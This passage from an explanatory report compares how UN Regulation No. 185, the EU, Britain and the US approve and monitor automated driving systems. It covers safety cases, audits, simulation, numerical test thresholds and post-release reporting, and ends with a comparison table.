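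Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the global technical regulation was binding on manufacturers everywhere in December 2026. UN News expected entry into force in roughly a month, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on companies, because each country has to decide how much of it to put into national law.

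Under both texts, the manufacturer must present a safety case and run an audited safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which it controls risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Simulation, track tests and road tests contribute evidence, and the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events and use what it learns to revise the list of hazards.

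The co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules set no maximum crash rate, but they do say that the system's driving must not cause a collision, and they compare the system with a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed clarification under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies this concept, and no single approach would count as better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore use different ideas of a competent and careful driver to justify their cars.

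This flexibility makes sense for a technology that is still changing, since a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and would encourage companies to design just to pass it. But it also makes approval depend heavily on the skill of the authority that reads the safety case, and a lenient authority's approval might look the same on paper as a careful one's.

Experts were already discussing amendments in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper that found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them. A Japanese paper raised the problem that end-to-end systems make decisions that are hard to reproduce or explain after a crash. The European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, using data on human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal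 driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is promising for monitoring cars that follow too closely, but like other measures of close calls, it would not reveal a car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the International Automobile Federation (FIA) welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

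### The European Union

The EU has had binding rules since 2022, and they are more specific than the UN texts. Under the European Commission's original regulation, an approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, whose certificate lasts at most three years. The authority also spot-checks the safety argument, tests selected functions on a track, observes the vehicle in real traffic, and deliberately introduces faults to see how the system reacts. Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to stage, but they must compare its results with physical tests and cannot substitute it for the tests the regulation prescribes. After approval, they must report relevant events.

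The regulation sets numerical limits for some manoeuvres. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

For a vehicle that cuts in, the limit depends on how fast the car is closing on it. Let v be the difference in speed, β the car's maximum braking, ρ the delay before it starts to brake and τ the time it needs to reach full braking. The values in the regulation match the formula

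shortest time to collision = v/2β + ρ + τ/2

For ordinary passengers, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 s and τ is 0.3 s. At a speed difference of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the threshold is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If the other vehicle leaves more time than that and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the car must avoid the collision. A tester can check this unambiguously, but only for the conditions in the test. The regulation gives low sun that dazzles the cameras as an example of a critical situation, and leaves the manufacturer to work out most such scenarios.

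The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for overall risk is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. They must also show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement is relevant to Koopman's objection, because the system in his example would pass the overall comparison but should fail the one for pedestrian crossings.

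European law also enforces a kind of staged release. The original regulation covers fully automated vehicles on predefined areas or routes and in car parks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) limits a manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, and makes it possible to lift this limit for automated valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h. If a company registered 1,500 robotaxis at the start of every year and kept each one running for ten hours a day, it would need about 2.8 years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it met the indicative figure. The limit keeps the possible harm small during that time, but it also slows the collection of evidence that could justify raising it.

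### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls for safety principles that aim at the level of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It doesn't express this standard as a crash rate. It provides for monitoring after authorisation and for inspectors who, somewhat as air accident investigators do, investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame.

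The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before that. The detailed division of work between audits, simulation and physical tests is left to regulations and guidance under the Act. IGARR reports in its news on vehicle regulation that Britain has also legislated to stop companies from describing a vehicle as self-driving without authorisation. This addresses a different danger, that buyers trust a driver-assistance system to do more than it can.

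### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority has to approve an ADS before release. Federal safety standards cover parts such as brakes and lights, but not how an ADS drives. A company that meets these standards can therefore start a driverless service without showing the federal government a safety case, an audit or simulation results, although a state may require permits. Federal oversight comes mainly after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

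In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on whether the UN draft would suit American law. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not put the text into its own regulations. Sidley also notes that American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, while the UN draft is less prescriptive. A safety case that persuades one expert and not another is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

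The administration is instead working on its own requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to ask for comments on how to assess the safety of an ADS, and expects to eventually identify driving skills that companies must demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. Such tests would be easier to enforce than a safety case, but passing them would have the same limits as passing any other test.

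NHTSA is also collecting comments, from 31 July 2026 until the end of July 2027, for new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, driverless deployment and monitoring. Other changes reduce the requirements. For example, Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to allow highly automated cars without a brake pedal.

As of December 2026, the four systems compare as follows:

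| | UN Regulation No. 185 | European Union | Britain | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Adopted by the forum, in force in late January 2027 at the earliest | In force, with limits on numbers and uses | Act passed, full system planned for 2027 | No ADS driving standard |
| Approval before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audit | Safety management system and safety case | Safety management system and safety concept | Details left to regulations and guidance | Not required |
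| Simulation | Accepted if credible | Accepted if validated, but cannot replace prescribed physical tests | Details left to regulations and guidance | Not required |
| Track and road tests | Both, as evidence for the safety case | Both, with some tests by the authority | Details left to regulations and guidance | Not required for the ADS |
| Monitoring after release | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer | Monitoring and incident inspectors | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
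| Numerical limit on overall risk | None | Indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | None in the Act | None |
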